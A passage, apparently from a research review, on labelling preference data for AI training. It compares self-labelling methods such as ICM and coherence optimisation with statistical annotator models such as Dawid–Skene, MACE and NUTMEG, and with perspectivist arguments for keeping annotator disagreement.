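| False, true, false, true | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |

If everything is marked true, the labels are easy to predict, but they contain two contradictions, and the formula counts each one from both sides. Preferring the correct reply both times gets the best score. Preferring the wrong reply both times is also a consistent rule, and it scores lower only because the model associates "more helpful" with being right. Preferring the correct reply only once follows no rule, so each label is hard to predict from the others.

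Trying every combination is impossible for thousands of items, so ICM builds the set gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few items, typically eight.
2. It picks another item, favouring those with a logical link to items already in the set, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable.
3. It repairs contradictions. For a contradictory pair of labels, it tries each consistent combination and adopts the best one if this raises the score.
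4. It keeps the new labels if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount d, it keeps them with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on.

With Wen and colleagues' settings, T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.2 after 2,000 steps. At the start, the search would accept 61% of changes that lower the score by 5, but after 2,000 steps it would accept only about 1%. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape from a poor start. The search can also undo early mistakes because it can return to items it has already labelled. When Wen and colleagues began with labels that were all wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell only moderately.

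Wen and colleagues added the repair step because maximising the score alone left many contradictions. The example suggests why. At their usual α of 50, the gap in P(D) between the first two rows becomes almost 24 points, while the penalty for contradiction stays at 4, so the all-true labelling would win. When they removed the consistency checks on Alpaca, a dataset of user requests with two replies each, the search almost always gave every item the same label.

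ICM thus gives higher scores to labels that follow a single rule. If half of a group of annotators prefer thorough replies and half prefer brief ones, an accurate record of their choices is hard to predict and scores badly. Labels that always pick the thorough reply score better, although they are wrong for the half who prefer brief ones.

### The 2.5-point lead on Alpaca

Wen and colleagues got their clearest win over ordinary human labels on Alpaca. The model trained on ICM's labels agreed with the test labels on 68.0% of items, compared with 65.5% for the model trained on human labels. The test had 933 items, so the 2.5-point lead is about 23 items.

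Each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. If the two errors were independent, the error on the difference would be about 2.2 points, and a lead of 2.5 points could easily be luck. But both models answered the same items, so the error depends on how often exactly one of them was right. If that happened on 20% of items, the error on the difference would be about 1.5 points and the lead could still be luck. If it happened on 10%, the error would be about 1 point and the lead would be fairly convincing. Wen and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of test items.

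The comparison also favoured ICM, because the human-trained model learned from single labels while the test used majority votes, on which a consistent labeller scores better. With enough single labels, a model can still learn which answer is more common, because the dissenting labels are outnumbered. But with only 2,048 training items, those dissenting labels could easily mislead it about which features of a reply matter. More human labels might therefore erase ICM's lead.

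### Errors that are easier to learn from

Equally accurate labels can differ in how useful they are for training. Wen and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. They used each set as examples in a Llama model's prompt, and ICM's labels produced substantially better results every time. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely.

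Two sets of 100 labels, one with random errors and one produced by ICM, might each contain 20 errors. The random errors fall anywhere, including on items the model would otherwise find easy, and each one contradicts the pattern in the rest of the labels. ICM's errors probably fall where the model's idea of a good answer differs from the reference. The model would have got many of those items wrong anyway, so learning from the errors does it little harm.

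Training on its own labels can improve a model because those labels are consistent with the model's own concept, even when they are no more accurate than human ones. A model could learn more from its own labels than from people's even if no person had made a mistake. Annotators with different tastes produce labels that follow several rules at once, which makes it harder for a model to learn a single rule from them. A developer who sees the score rise therefore cannot infer that the human labels were wrong.

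Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with labels whose mistakes were scattered at random. Human errors, like ICM's, are not random, since people may share misconceptions or be misled by a confident tone. A comparison with equally accurate labels from real people could therefore show a smaller difference.

### What the model already knows

Wen and colleagues found a much larger gain on a task with a factual answer. The model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written, with the bloggers' own statements of their gender as the reference. Five annotators got 60% of the test pairs right. ICM reached 80%, as high as training on the correct labels. Majority preference can't explain this result, because the reference did not come from a vote. The annotators were poor at the task, and the model had learned patterns from its training text that they could not see.

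Wen and colleagues designed the test with poems about the sun so that ICM would have to fail, and it only matched chance. ICM was told only to judge which poem was better, and a preference for the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem. They describe such concepts as not "salient" to the model. A few labels from the person who likes the sun could have supplied the preference that ICM's search did not find.

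Most real preferences lie between these extremes. In the first version of their paper, Wen and colleagues reported success on one of them, judging how helpful, harmless and honest an assistant is. They used part of the data used to develop Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came to nearly 400,000 examples. They labelled 6,000 of these with ICM, trained a reward model on them, used that model to label the rest, and then trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

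They then used each reward model to train an assistant. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons, but the judge was another Anthropic reward model rather than people. According to the abstract, both the reward model and the assistant outperformed their human-supervised counterparts.

The January 2026 revision makes a narrower claim. It compares reward models based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, ICM beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2 points for Haiku and 6 points for Sonnet. When the human labels also covered 5,000 pairs, ICM was still slightly ahead for Haiku but fell behind for Sonnet.

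Sonnet's loss came largely from two difficult parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on mathematics. Most of the reward models were near chance on these, but Sonnet reached 66% after training on 5,000 human labels. It learned distinctions from those labels that it did not produce by itself, so the labels cannot have been mostly noise. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with SER, which roughly matched the full labels on the two smaller models but trailed the full labels by an average of 1.1 points on the largest. Each study tested few models, so this is only a hint that stronger models gain more from good human labels.

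Even the early claims about self-training left a role for people. In their summary of *Unsupervised Elicitation* for Anthropic's alignment blog, Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that someone still has to describe the task or write the principles, because the algorithm gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

### Simpler methods and larger datasets

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM contributed to its performance by trying much simpler methods on the same datasets. One method was to prompt the model with a few randomly labelled examples. Across datasets, this recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Randomly labelled examples can show a model what the task looks like and what form the answer should take, but they cannot teach it which answers are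 right.

The result was most striking on Alpaca, where a single example with a random label came within one point of several examples with the dataset's real labels. The content of the human labels made little difference there, so noise in them can hardly have held the model back. Correct labels did matter on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they took the model to 68%, compared with at most about 61% for random labels.

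In a method called consistent bootstrapping, the model labels some items, the program removes contradictions, and the resulting labels become examples for labelling the next batch. This method recovered more of the gap, with 83% to 100% recovered when the labels were used in prompts and 91% to 99% when Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned the model on them. They got close to the result of training on about 2,000 correct labels without ICM's computationally intensive score, and they conclude that this result is not a very demanding standard.

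The results changed when Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 training items instead of 2,000. Fine-tuning on the datasets' own labels gained about 10 points. The self-labelling methods either gained less, in most cases nothing, or collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Alpaca's own labels are human preferences, and 10 points is four times ICM's lead in the original comparison. The researchers did not run ICM at this size, so it might do better than the simpler methods. Still, their result supports the view that ICM had beaten a small sample of human labels, not human labelling in general.

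They could not reproduce ICM's success on Alpaca. When they ran Wen and colleagues' code with settings that Wen's team confirmed, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the program had finished 256 items. Stopping the search at its peak would have required correct labels, which the method is meant to do without. The search was also slow. Labelling 256 items took hours on four high-end processors because each step recalculates the probability of every label in the set. The bootstrapping method labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

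Two further problems affect the original comparisons. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended with a stray space, which led the Llama models to predict a number next and may have lowered their scores. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the correct answers. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and four of the candidate answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, are all wrong. The rule required all four to get the same label, so a model that labeled London correctly would automatically label the other three correctly. ICM's result on that dataset therefore relied partly on outside labels. Neither the rule nor this leak of label information applies to Alpaca.

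### Which concept the labels share

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) attribute the content of labels made without annotators to pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set, taking each answer in turn and conditioning on the ones before it. ICM's P(D) is similar but conditions each label on all the others. Choosing a coherent set favors simple explanations, because a set that follows one rule takes fewer bits to describe.

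Qiu and colleagues prove that a pretrained model is a good source of these probabilities, in the sense that the guaranteed minimum accuracy is higher the closer the model is to the process that generated the true answers. They caution that this guarantee covers only the worst case and does not show that coherence beats other methods in practice. On their account, pretraining has already supplied the supervision. If so, self-training replaces the judgments of a known group of annotators with patterns from a vast body of text whose writers were not chosen to represent the users.

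They also give an example in which the most coherent answers are not the most popular ones. People say which sauce they use on burgers and which on fries. Thirty per cent use mayonnaise on both. The other 70% never use it and split evenly among four combinations: mustard or something else on burgers, with ketchup or something else on fries. So 35% of people use mustard on burgers and 35% use ketchup on fries, which makes each more popular than mayonnaise. But each of the four combinations has only 17.5% of people, so mayonnaise on both is the most common complete set of answers and the most coherent.

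On each question, mayonnaise is the least popular choice, with 30% against 35% for each alternative. A method that maximised coherence would answer "mayonnaise" both times, and so would never match a reference based on the most common answer. Self-training can therefore replace divided opinion with the views of a minority, rather than the most common view on each question, if the model has learned that the minority's preferences are consistent with each other.

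Too much optimisation can also do harm. Qiu and colleagues repeatedly resampled a small Llama model's answers to GSM8K problems to make them more coherent. Average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, but accuracy in each run's best round, typically around the twentieth, averaged 46%. Some of that gap comes from choosing the best round in hindsight. Some earlier runs had also collapsed onto a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, a problem the researchers reduced by drawing half the samples from the model's original predictions.

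The labels may share a concept other than the one the developer asked for. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with consistent patterns that compete with the truth. They used the bootstrapping method as a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, along with methods that read a model's internal activity. On mathematics problems, they added a line saying that a professor had given a particular answer, which was right half the time. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

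Another experiment used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced coherent labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the truth. A developer could discover this on a factual task by checking some of the labels. It would be harder to discover on a matter of taste or value, because labels that follow the distinction the model tends to draw might look like a reasonable opinion.

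Canavan and colleagues then mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. They wanted confident labels for the mathematics and uncertain ones for the politics. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. A share of 50% would mean a method was equally confident about both. No method that lacked correct labels for these tasks reached 60%, although some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

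This matters for any loop that selects its training data by confidence. SER and SSRM assume that confident labels are more likely to be correct, but a disputed political claim may have no correct label. Canavan and colleagues did not test these two methods, which start with some human labels and might learn from them where people disagree. Without evidence that they do, developers cannot rely on a confidence filter to keep contested questions out of the training data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, discussed in a later section, faces the same problem because it applies ICM to moral questions.

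## Statistical models that infer one correct answer from many annotators

Statisticians were producing labels more accurate than one person's long before language models labelled their own training data. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) worked on patient records in which several doctors had taken a history from the same patient and recorded different answers. They showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their method was the first latent-truth model.

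These models supply the best argument for treating disagreement as noise. If every item has a right answer and people make mistakes independently, they tend to agree on the right answer more often than on any wrong one. A majority vote is then usually more accurate than one person, and a model that can distinguish careful people from careless ones is more accurate still. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) calculates that if people know 70% of the answers to a set of true-or-false questions and guess the rest, such a model needs only nine of them to settle 95% of the questions with at least 99% confidence.

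Low agreement between annotators doesn't rule out a right answer. For *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) had up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence choose the dictionary sense of a word. Dawid and Skene's model, applied to their choices, gave one sense a high probability for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. A developer who saw only the trained annotators' disagreement might have concluded that those words were too ambiguous to have a right answer. The crowdsourced labels also cost less than half as much as labels produced by the conventional method.

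### Hidden labels and confusion matrices

Dawid and Skene's model describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label that records how often the person gives each possible label. The matrix can show, for example, that a doctor who diagnoses disease too readily is almost always right about sick patients but often wrong about healthy ones. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

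Write π(k) for the share of items whose true label is k, and θ_j(k, l) for the probability that annotator j gives label l to such an item. The probability of all the labels on one item is then

P(labels) = Σ_k π(k) × Π_j θ_j(k, label from j).

The sum runs over the possible true labels because the true one is unknown. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all items, and fitting the model means finding the values of π and θ that maximize it. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities is valid only if their mistakes are independent given the true label.

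The difficulty is circular. With the true labels, a researcher could count each person's mistakes, and with everyone's error rates, she could work out the most probable labels. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

1. The M-step takes the current labels as given and recalculates π and every confusion matrix from them.
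2. The E-step takes π and the matrices as given and recalculates the probability of each possible true label for every item.

No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can settle on a local maximum instead of the best overall solution. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". Self-training loops are circular in the same way, but every round of EM uses several people's labels for each item.

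### One round by hand

Suppose five annotators each solve eight arithmetic problems by choosing the left-hand (L) or right-hand (R) answer. The correct choice is L for problems 1 to 4 and R for problems 5 to 8, but the model has only the annotators' labels. Ana and Ben are careful. Cleo, Dan and Eva each make three mistakes, including one on problem 4.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
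| Ana | L | L | L | L | R | R | R | R |
| Ben | L | L | L | L | R | R | R | R |
| Cleo | R | L | L | R | R | R | R | L |
| Dan | L | R | L | R | L | R | R | R |
| Eva | L | L | R | R | R | L | R | R |
| Majority | L | L | L | R | R | R | R | R |

The majority vote is wrong on problem 4, but the M-step still treats the majority votes in the bottom row as the truth. Three of the eight are L, so π(L) is 3/8 and π(R) is 5/8. Ana chose L on all three "L" problems and R on four of the five "R" problems. Cleo, Dan and Eva each chose L on two of the three and R on four of the five, although on different problems.

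| | Chooses L when the answer is L | Chooses R when the answer is R |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cleo, Dan, Eva | 0.67 | 0.8 |

For the E-step on problem 4, the algorithm compares how well each possible answer explains the five labels. If the answer is L, Ana and Ben are right and the others are wrong:

3/8 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.0139.

If the answer is R, Ana and Ben are wrong and the others are right:

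5/8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0128.

The probability of L is 0.0139 / (0.0139 + 0.0128), or 52%, so one round has narrowly overturned a three-to-two vote for R. In the next M-step, problem 4 counts slightly more as an L than as an R, which improves Ana's and Ben's matrices and worsens the other three. The probability of L rises to 91% after the second round and then approaches 100%.

The algorithm found the right answer without any labels known to be correct. It relied on the seven other problems, where Ana and Ben were always in the majority and the other annotators sometimes weren't. A reward model trained on these corrected labels would learn from better data than one trained on the majority vote, and the correction wouldn't erase anyone's opinion.

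### Adding difficulty and guessing

Dawid and Skene's model has no measure of how hard an item is. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added one in their model GLAD, which gives each labeller an ability α and each item a positive number β that is larger for easier items. The probability that the labeller is right is

1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)).

A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an easier item (β = 1.5) and 60% of the time on a harder one (β = 0.2). On the hardest items, every labeller's chance of being right approaches 50%, so a mistake on one of them is weaker evidence of low ability than a mistake on an easy item.

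Whitehill and colleagues tested the idea on simulated images, half of them easy and half hard. Good labellers got 95% of the hard images right and bad labellers 54%. Majority voting produced the wrong label for 11.2% of the images, Dawid and Skene's model for 8.4% and GLAD for 4.5%. On 160 photographs of smiles, which labellers classified as showing enjoyment or politeness, GLAD agreed with two certified experts 78.12% of the time and majority voting agreed with them 71.88% of the time, a difference of ten photographs.

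Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, were more worried about crowdworkers who click through a task to get paid. In their model, MACE, each annotator has a probability θ of trying on any given item. An annotator who tries always gives the true label. One who doesn't try chooses a label by personal habit, such as always clicking the first option or choosing at random. Hovy and colleagues concede that people who try still make mistakes, but assuming they don't leaves fewer quantities to estimate.

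On a set of 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, MACE recovered 93% of the expert labels, compared with 90% for the majority vote. The estimated θ correlated at 0.91 with how often each annotator was right, while an annotator's average agreement with the others correlated at only 0.78. When Hovy and colleagues kept only the three-quarters of questions on which MACE was most confident, accuracy reached 98%.

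Experts could supply an answer for every item in these tests. MACE also cannot represent a person who tries and still gives a different label, so it models any such label as a guess.

### Two annotators with a different taste

Now the five annotators judge eight pairs of replies to a user instead of arithmetic problems, and all five take care. Ana, Ben and Cleo choose the briefer reply, while Dan and Eva choose the friendlier one. On pairs 1, 4, 5 and 8 the briefer reply is also the friendlier one, so everyone agrees. On the other four pairs they split three to two.

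| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo | L | L | L | L | R | R | R | R |
| Dan, Eva | L | R | R | L | R | L | L | R |

The majority vote matches Ana's row, so the M-step gives Ana, Ben and Cleo perfect confusion matrices. Dan chose L on two of the four "L" pairs and R on two of the four "R" pairs, so both of his figures are 50%, the rate expected from tossing a coin. Eva's figures are the same.

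A label of L from Dan multiplies the odds of L by the chance that he chooses L when it is right, divided by the chance that he chooses L when it is wrong. Here that is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so his label does not change the odds. In the arithmetic example, where Dan made careless mistakes, his final figures were 50% on the "L" problems and 75% on the "R" problems, and a label of L from him doubled the odds. The model therefore gives Dan less weight when he is careful but has an unusual taste than when he is careless.

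The E-step then assigns the shorter reply a probability of 100% on every pair, including the four where two in five people preferred the longer one. Further rounds change nothing. MACE would estimate a θ of zero for Dan and Eva, which means guessing every time, even though none of their answers was a guess.

If their taste had conflicted with the majority's on all eight pairs, the model would have reversed their labels, treating Dan's vote for the friendlier reply as evidence for the briefer one. Someone who is always wrong about a two-way choice is as informative as someone who is always right, and Passonneau and Carpenter point out that the Dawid–Skene model uses this. GLAD gives such people a negative ability score, which Whitehill and colleagues attribute to malice or "a consistent misunderstanding".

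GLAD's difficulty measure reduces the penalty because the model rates divided pairs as difficult and penalizes annotators less for missing difficult items. But GLAD still infers one answer per pair, so it treats an evenly divided pair as a very difficult question rather than one with two acceptable answers.

The labels do contain evidence of Dan and Eva's shared taste. They gave the same label on all eight pairs, which two people tossing coins would do only once in 256 attempts. But the model assumes that people depart from the true label independently, and it has no quantity that could represent two people departing from it together.

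Real datasets show a similar effect. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, searched for datasets that still included known spammers and found only two usable ones among 22 candidates. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and the researchers who collected the data had identified 19 of the raters as spammers through quality checks. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork, and 40 of the workers were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by reliability with MACE and two other measures, then removed people starting with the lowest-ranked.

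The methods often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. On the crowdwork survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On the harmful-language data, MACE was slightly more accurate than keeping everyone, as long as it removed fewer than 10% of annotators. With every method, removing more people eventually moved the average label away from the average among non-spammers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators.

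They attribute this to how spammers behave. Most spammers gave labels that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of choosing at random. If the majority often chooses "not harmful", an annotator who clicks it 350 times may agree with the majority more than a careful annotator with an unusual view does. MACE handled the repeaters better than the other methods on the harmful-language data because it can learn that an annotator always gives one answer. The experiment is somewhat unfair to MACE, which normally weights annotators' labels instead of removing annotators, but a weight near zero has much the same effect on the result as removal.

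### Checking whether one answer key exists

Anthropologists faced the same problem when informants gave different answers about their own culture. Romney and colleagues developed cultural consensus theory to infer the correct answers and how well each informant knew them. Unlike the models above, it includes a test of whether the informants share one set of answers.

In their theory, each informant i has a competence D_i, the probability of knowing the answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know it guesses among the L options. Two informants give matching answers if both know the answer, and otherwise match with probability 1/L, so

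P(match) = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L.

Rearranging the formula gives the product D_i D_j, which for true-or-false questions is twice the share of matching answers minus 1. Two informants give only one equation for their two unknown competences. Three informants form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns, so we can calculate their competences from agreement alone.

Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. For three of the students, the corrected agreement was 0.35 between the first and second, 0.25 between the first and third, and 0.70 between the second and third. The first student's estimated competence is therefore √(0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70) = 0.35, and the same method gives 0.99 for the second and 0.71 for the third. Marking their responses against the correct answers gave competences of 0.35, 0.80 and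 0.80. With all 41 students, the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the marks.

The method also recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. It failed on the false statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* had the last name Burton, which most of the students believed.

To check whether one answer key exists, Romney and colleagues use the full table of corrected agreements, one for each pair of people. If everybody draws on the same key, each entry is close to the product of the two people's competences. Factor analysis splits the table into separate patterns of agreement and gives each an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement that pattern accounts for. One shared key produces one large eigenvalue and several small ones. Romney and colleagues require the first eigenvalue to be several times the second and everybody's score on the first pattern to be positive. The data from the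 general knowledge test met these requirements, with a first eigenvalue of 13.95 and a second of 2.71.

The brief and friendly replies don't fit a single answer key. Dan and Eva match on every pair, so their competences multiply to 1 and each must be 1. The same goes for Ana and Ben. Ana and Dan should then match on every pair too, but they match on half, for a corrected agreement of 0. The eigenvalues, 3 and 2, are the numbers of people who hold each taste. In the arithmetic example, by contrast, Cleo and Dan each have a corrected agreement of 0.25 with Ana. Under a single answer key, their corrected agreement with each other should be 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06, which is close to the 0 in the table.

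Romney and colleagues found both outcomes among residents of a Guatemalan town who had sorted 27 diseases. When 24 people sorted them into contagious and non-contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, and everyone's score was positive, so these people shared a set of beliefs about contagion. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. The researchers wondered whether there were two cultures and analysed the other 12 people separately, but those 12 shared no answer key either (24% and 22%).

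Romney and colleagues concluded that there was no "correct" list of hot and cold medicines to recover, though a latent-truth model would have produced one anyway. They also wrote that their theory assumes shared beliefs, not idiosyncratic preferences, and that "preference" data would need other models.

The eigenvalue test is good at detecting an evenly divided public, but it can easily miss a minority of one in five. Suppose eight careful people hold one view, two hold another, and the views conflict on a quarter of the questions. Corrected agreement is 1 within each group and 0.5 between them. The eigenvalues are 8.6 and 1.4, a ratio of about six, which is higher than the ratio for the general knowledge test, and all the scores are positive. The data would pass, and the model would estimate the two dissenters' competence at roughly 0.6 and everyone else's at almost 1.

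Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose a different check: measuring how well a single answer key and a set of competences predict people's answers. This could reveal more if researchers applied it to each person, because the majority's key would predict Dan's answers no better than a coin toss.

Both checks need many questions that the same people have answered, and preference datasets with one label per pair have none. The theory also treats each question separately, as *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) points out, so what is learned from one question can't be applied to a similar one. This is tolerable for an anthropologist asking about 27 diseases but a serious handicap for a developer with 100,000 pairs of replies.

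### One answer for each group

If a dataset contains more than one answer key, a model may be able to infer each of them. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE by giving each item a separate true label for each subgroup of annotators. It assumes that an annotator who tries gives her subgroup's label, while one who doesn't try follows a personal habit, as in MACE. Given that Dan and Eva belong to one group and the other three to another, NUTMEG could recover both tastes and rate all five people as fully competent. Group membership has to come from another source, such as a questionnaire about age or education.

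Ivey and colleagues tested it on simulated data, where they knew each annotator's true label for every item. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. The two groups had opposite true labels on some items, and the researchers varied the share of such items from none to all. Each annotator also ignored the true label at an individual rate, averaging up to 25%. Every item received five labels.

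As the groups disagreed on more items, the older models still recovered the majority's labels but got more and more of the minority's wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its estimates of each annotator's competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Anyone using MACE on such data could dismiss good annotators as bad. NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and its accuracy for the minority fell by about another 4% as guessing increased from none to 25%.

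The shortage of minority labels explains much of this. With five randomly chosen annotators per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of the items (0.8⁵ = 33%) have no minority label. For these, NUTMEG finds other items on which the majority gave the same answer and averages the minority's labels on them. The result is a guess based on how the minority usually labels such items, not evidence about the item itself.

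Ivey and colleagues then varied the size of the minority, with the groups disagreeing on 20% of items and annotators guessing 10% of the time. Five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of the true labels of a 30% minority, but even 15 were not enough to do this for a 10% minority. Similarly, with five labels per item, a 30% minority would by chance have no label on 17% of items, and a 10% minority would need about 17 labels per item to be left out that rarely.

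The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the groups agreed on 80% of items. A model that assigned the majority's true labels to everyone would already be right about the minority 80% of the time. NUTMEG got a little over half of the remaining 20% right. Ivey and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to represent small groups recruit enough people from each, because reaching a tenth of the population by adding randomly chosen annotators is expensive.

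The simulation also suits NUTMEG because it follows NUTMEG's assumptions that everyone in a group has the same true opinion and that the researchers know who belongs to which group. To test NUTMEG on real people, Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset of texts rated for politeness and offensiveness by annotators whose age, gender, race and education were known. They trained language models on the labels that NUTMEG inferred for each group, then measured how closely each model's predicted probabilities matched the spread of labels from new annotators in that group.

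For politeness, these models came closer than models trained on majority votes, on MACE's labels or on everyone's individual labels. Their advantage over individual labels suggests that some noise was worth removing, and their advantage over MACE suggests that some group differences were worth keeping. For offensiveness, the methods didn't differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues read the offensive texts and found that most depended heavily on personal judgment. For example, some people object to an encouraging remark because it contains a swear word, and others don't. If such differences are unrelated to age, gender, race and education, grouping people by those categories can't capture them. A later section covers how far demographic groups explain labels in general.

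NUTMEG also assumes one correct answer within each group. If Eva belonged to a group of women who mostly preferred brief replies, the model would lower its estimate of her competence, just as Dawid and Skene's would. A developer who chooses the wrong categories can therefore still erase the same minority views while appearing to protect them.

### Finding the groups in the labels

Researchers can also look for groups of annotators who label similarly, without asking who they are. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, did this for 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They calculated how much each pair of annotators agreed, beyond chance, on the items both had labelled. A clustering algorithm then grouped annotators who tended to agree. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, it divided 11 annotators into two groups of three and one of five.

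Each group then voted on each item, and Belay and colleagues trained models to predict each group's verdict. According to their abstract, this approach classified texts significantly better than training on the overall majority vote or modelling every annotator individually. It also takes fewer resources than training a separate model for each person, which becomes impractical when a dataset has thousands of annotators.

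Clustering would easily find the two tastes in the example of the brief and friendly replies, because agreement beyond chance is perfect within each group and zero between them. It would have more trouble with the arithmetic problems, where Cleo, Dan and Eva agree with one another no more often than they would by chance. The algorithm still has to put each of them in a group, and a group of careless people would look like a third point of view in the results. Ivey and colleagues suggest that NUTMEG could use groups found by clustering, though they did not test this. The combination would at least add an estimate of how often each person guesses.

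Belay and colleagues also fix the number of groups in advance, based on the smallest number of annotators that any item has, often three. They prefer an odd number so that votes between groups don't tie. The number of groups therefore depends on how many labels the project could afford, not on how many different views its annotators hold.

They then evaluate the results against the overall majority vote, so a model gets no credit for reproducing the labels of an outvoted group. The higher scores show that groups of like-minded annotators contain useful information, but not whether the minority's views were preserved.

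## The arguments for and against keeping disagreement

Latent-truth models work well when every item has a right answer, but they can treat an unusual taste as a mistake. Perspectivists argue that developers should keep annotators' differing labels instead. They give several arguments, and an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Sentences with more than one reading

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) lists seven "myths" about annotation, beginning with the ideas that every item has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. Its main examples come from medical text, where workers chose the relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors use in some scans, to a disease in patients with kidney failure. Some workers chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both readings are reasonable, and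 most experts could not decide between them.

The argument for keeping disagreement starts from the premise that careful readers can reasonably interpret the same sentence differently. A single label records only one interpretation, while the spread of labels shows how clear the sentence is. Aroyo and Welty conclude that projects should collect many labels per item and use the spread. In their task, the spread stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence.

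The "crowd truth" approach scores a relation by dividing its votes by the square root of the sum of every relation's squared votes. If six workers choose "treats" and four choose "prevents", "treats" scores 6 / √(6² + 4²) = 0.83 and "prevents" scores 0.55. If all ten choose "treats", it scores 1. Sentences without a high score count for less in training and testing, so a model's mistakes on unclear sentences matter little.

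One objection to keeping disagreement is that some of it is just error. Aroyo and Welty agree, and they remove any worker who consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other worker. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality workers. This filter would probably keep Dan and Eva, the annotators from the last section who preferred friendly replies, because they agree with each other. But if the project had recruited Dan without Eva, he would have looked like a spammer.

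Aroyo and Welty also make a much larger claim, that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely related to consensus. Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, replies that perspectivists confuse truth with sincerity. A sincere label shows what an annotator believes, but the belief may be false. The larger claim also conflicts with the aim of protecting minorities, because if consensus made something true, people who are outvoted would be wrong by definition.

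Aroyo and Welty themselves rely on right answers when they compare the crowd with medical experts. They report an average accuracy of 81% for the crowd and 79% for the experts. The experts trail only because they scored 31% on one relation, "associated with". On the other eleven, they averaged 84% and the crowd 80%. Some of the experts' mistakes came from relying on what they knew instead of what the sentence said. For example, they marked haemophilia as a cause of a joint disease, although the sentence mentioned only a "relationship". The case for keeping both labels on the gadolinium sentence requires only the premise that some sentences have several acceptable readings, not a new theory of truth.

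### Weak and strong perspectivism

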